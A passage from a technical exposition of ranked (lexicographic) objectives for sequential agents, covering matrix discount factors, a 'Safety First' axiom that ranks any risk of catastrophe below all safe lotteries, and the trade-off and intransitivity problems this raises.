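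Ranked objectives can therefore keep different discount factors. Let the waiting step have a reward of (0, 0) and the multiplier

$$\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Option X is now worth (1, 0) and option Y is worth (0, 1.5), so the agent prefers X. After the waiting step they are worth (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.75), and it still prefers X. Waiting never changes the agent's preference between two options. The agent compares second entries only when the first entries tie, and multiplying the difference in first entries by 0.9 and the difference in second entries by 0.5 doesn't change the sign of either. The agent is memoryless and never has to revise a plan.

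This agent satisfies all of Pitis's premises except continuity, so his theorem depends on that axiom. The drawback is that the first objective determines almost every choice.

Temporal indifference rules out different discount factors. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with a common parameter the recursion becomes $u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\gamma\,u(\tau)$, with the same $\gamma$ at every level. In the example, if the waiting step comes first and the two continuations are X and nothing, the agent is indifferent only if $\gamma=0.9$. With Y in place of X, it is indifferent only if $\gamma=0.5$.

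Giving each event its own parameter wouldn't help, since both tests use the same event. For ranked objectives, even this version of the axiom is much stronger than memorylessness, because it requires each event to discount all levels equally.

### The safety-first axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many levels there are. Shakerinava and colleagues get exactly two from an axiom they call Safety First. It introduces an outcome $o^\dagger$, which we can think of as a catastrophe, and requires that for all lotteries $p$ and $q$ without this outcome and every $\varepsilon>0$,

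$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\ \prec\ q.$$

So any lottery with a chance of catastrophe, however small, is worse than any safe lottery. Independence extends this to two risky lotteries, because we can cancel the risk they share and compare what remains. If continuity holds among safe outcomes, each safe outcome has utility $(0,u')$ for some ordinary utility $u'$, and the catastrophe has utility $(-1,0)$. The first entry for a lottery is then minus the probability of catastrophe. A plan with a 1 per cent risk and a utility of 5 if no catastrophe occurs is worth (−0.01, 4.95). It beats a plan with a 1.1 per cent risk and a utility of 1,000, which is worth (−0.011, 989).

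In a sequence, every event that isn't terminal has the reward $(0,r(e))$ and the multiplier

$$\Gamma(e)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ r(e)&\gamma(e)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The safety level has a multiplier of 1 because the first entry of any sequence can only be 0 or −1, and no other positive multiplier keeps it to those values. Delay therefore doesn't make a catastrophe less bad. The $r(e)$ in the lower left cancels the reward of $e$ if a catastrophe follows, so a hundred good years followed by a catastrophe are exactly as bad as a catastrophe today, and an agent that is certain to suffer one has no reason to postpone it. Anyone who finds this implausible needs a model with more than one degree of catastrophe.

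Requiring temporal indifference for all lotteries would force the second level's discount factor to be 1 too. Shakerinava and colleagues instead suggest requiring it only for safe outcomes, which gives the second level its own constant discount factor.

They also prove that with finitely many states and actions, an agent with ranked objectives has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. An agent that maximises one objective subject to a limit on another may need to randomise, and its best policy can depend on where it starts. However, their proof assumes every diagonal entry is below 1, so covering the safety level requires a further argument.

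### When the second level matters

The main objection to ranked objectives is that the lower levels matter only in exact ties. Two plans can tie if both are completely safe, or if a simple model assigns them the same risk. But an agent that estimates the risks of real plans to many decimal places will almost never find two that are equal. It would then give up any amount of ordinary utility to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, even if its estimates were far less accurate than that. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their model suits only objectives that can't be traded off, and that these may be less common in practice.

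Treating nearly equal risks as ties creates a different problem, because it can make the agent's preferences intransitive. Suppose the agent ignores differences in risk of up to one percentage point, and three plans have risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 per cent and utilities of 1, 2 and 3. The agent prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because each has higher utility and the difference in risk is ignored. But it prefers the first to the third, because that difference in risk is too large to ignore.

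Giving the catastrophe a large but finite penalty makes trade-offs possible again, but it brings back the changing weights. Suppose a catastrophe has an undiscounted penalty of 1,000, while ordinary rewards have a discount factor of 0.9. A 1 per cent risk then has an expected penalty of 10. Ignoring the later rewards that a catastrophe would destroy, the agent accepts this risk for an immediate reward of 15. When it plans the same choice ten steps ahead, the reward counts for only $15\times0.9^{10}\approx5.2$, so it plans to refuse. To carry out that plan, it has to reduce the weight on ordinary rewards by a tenth at every step.
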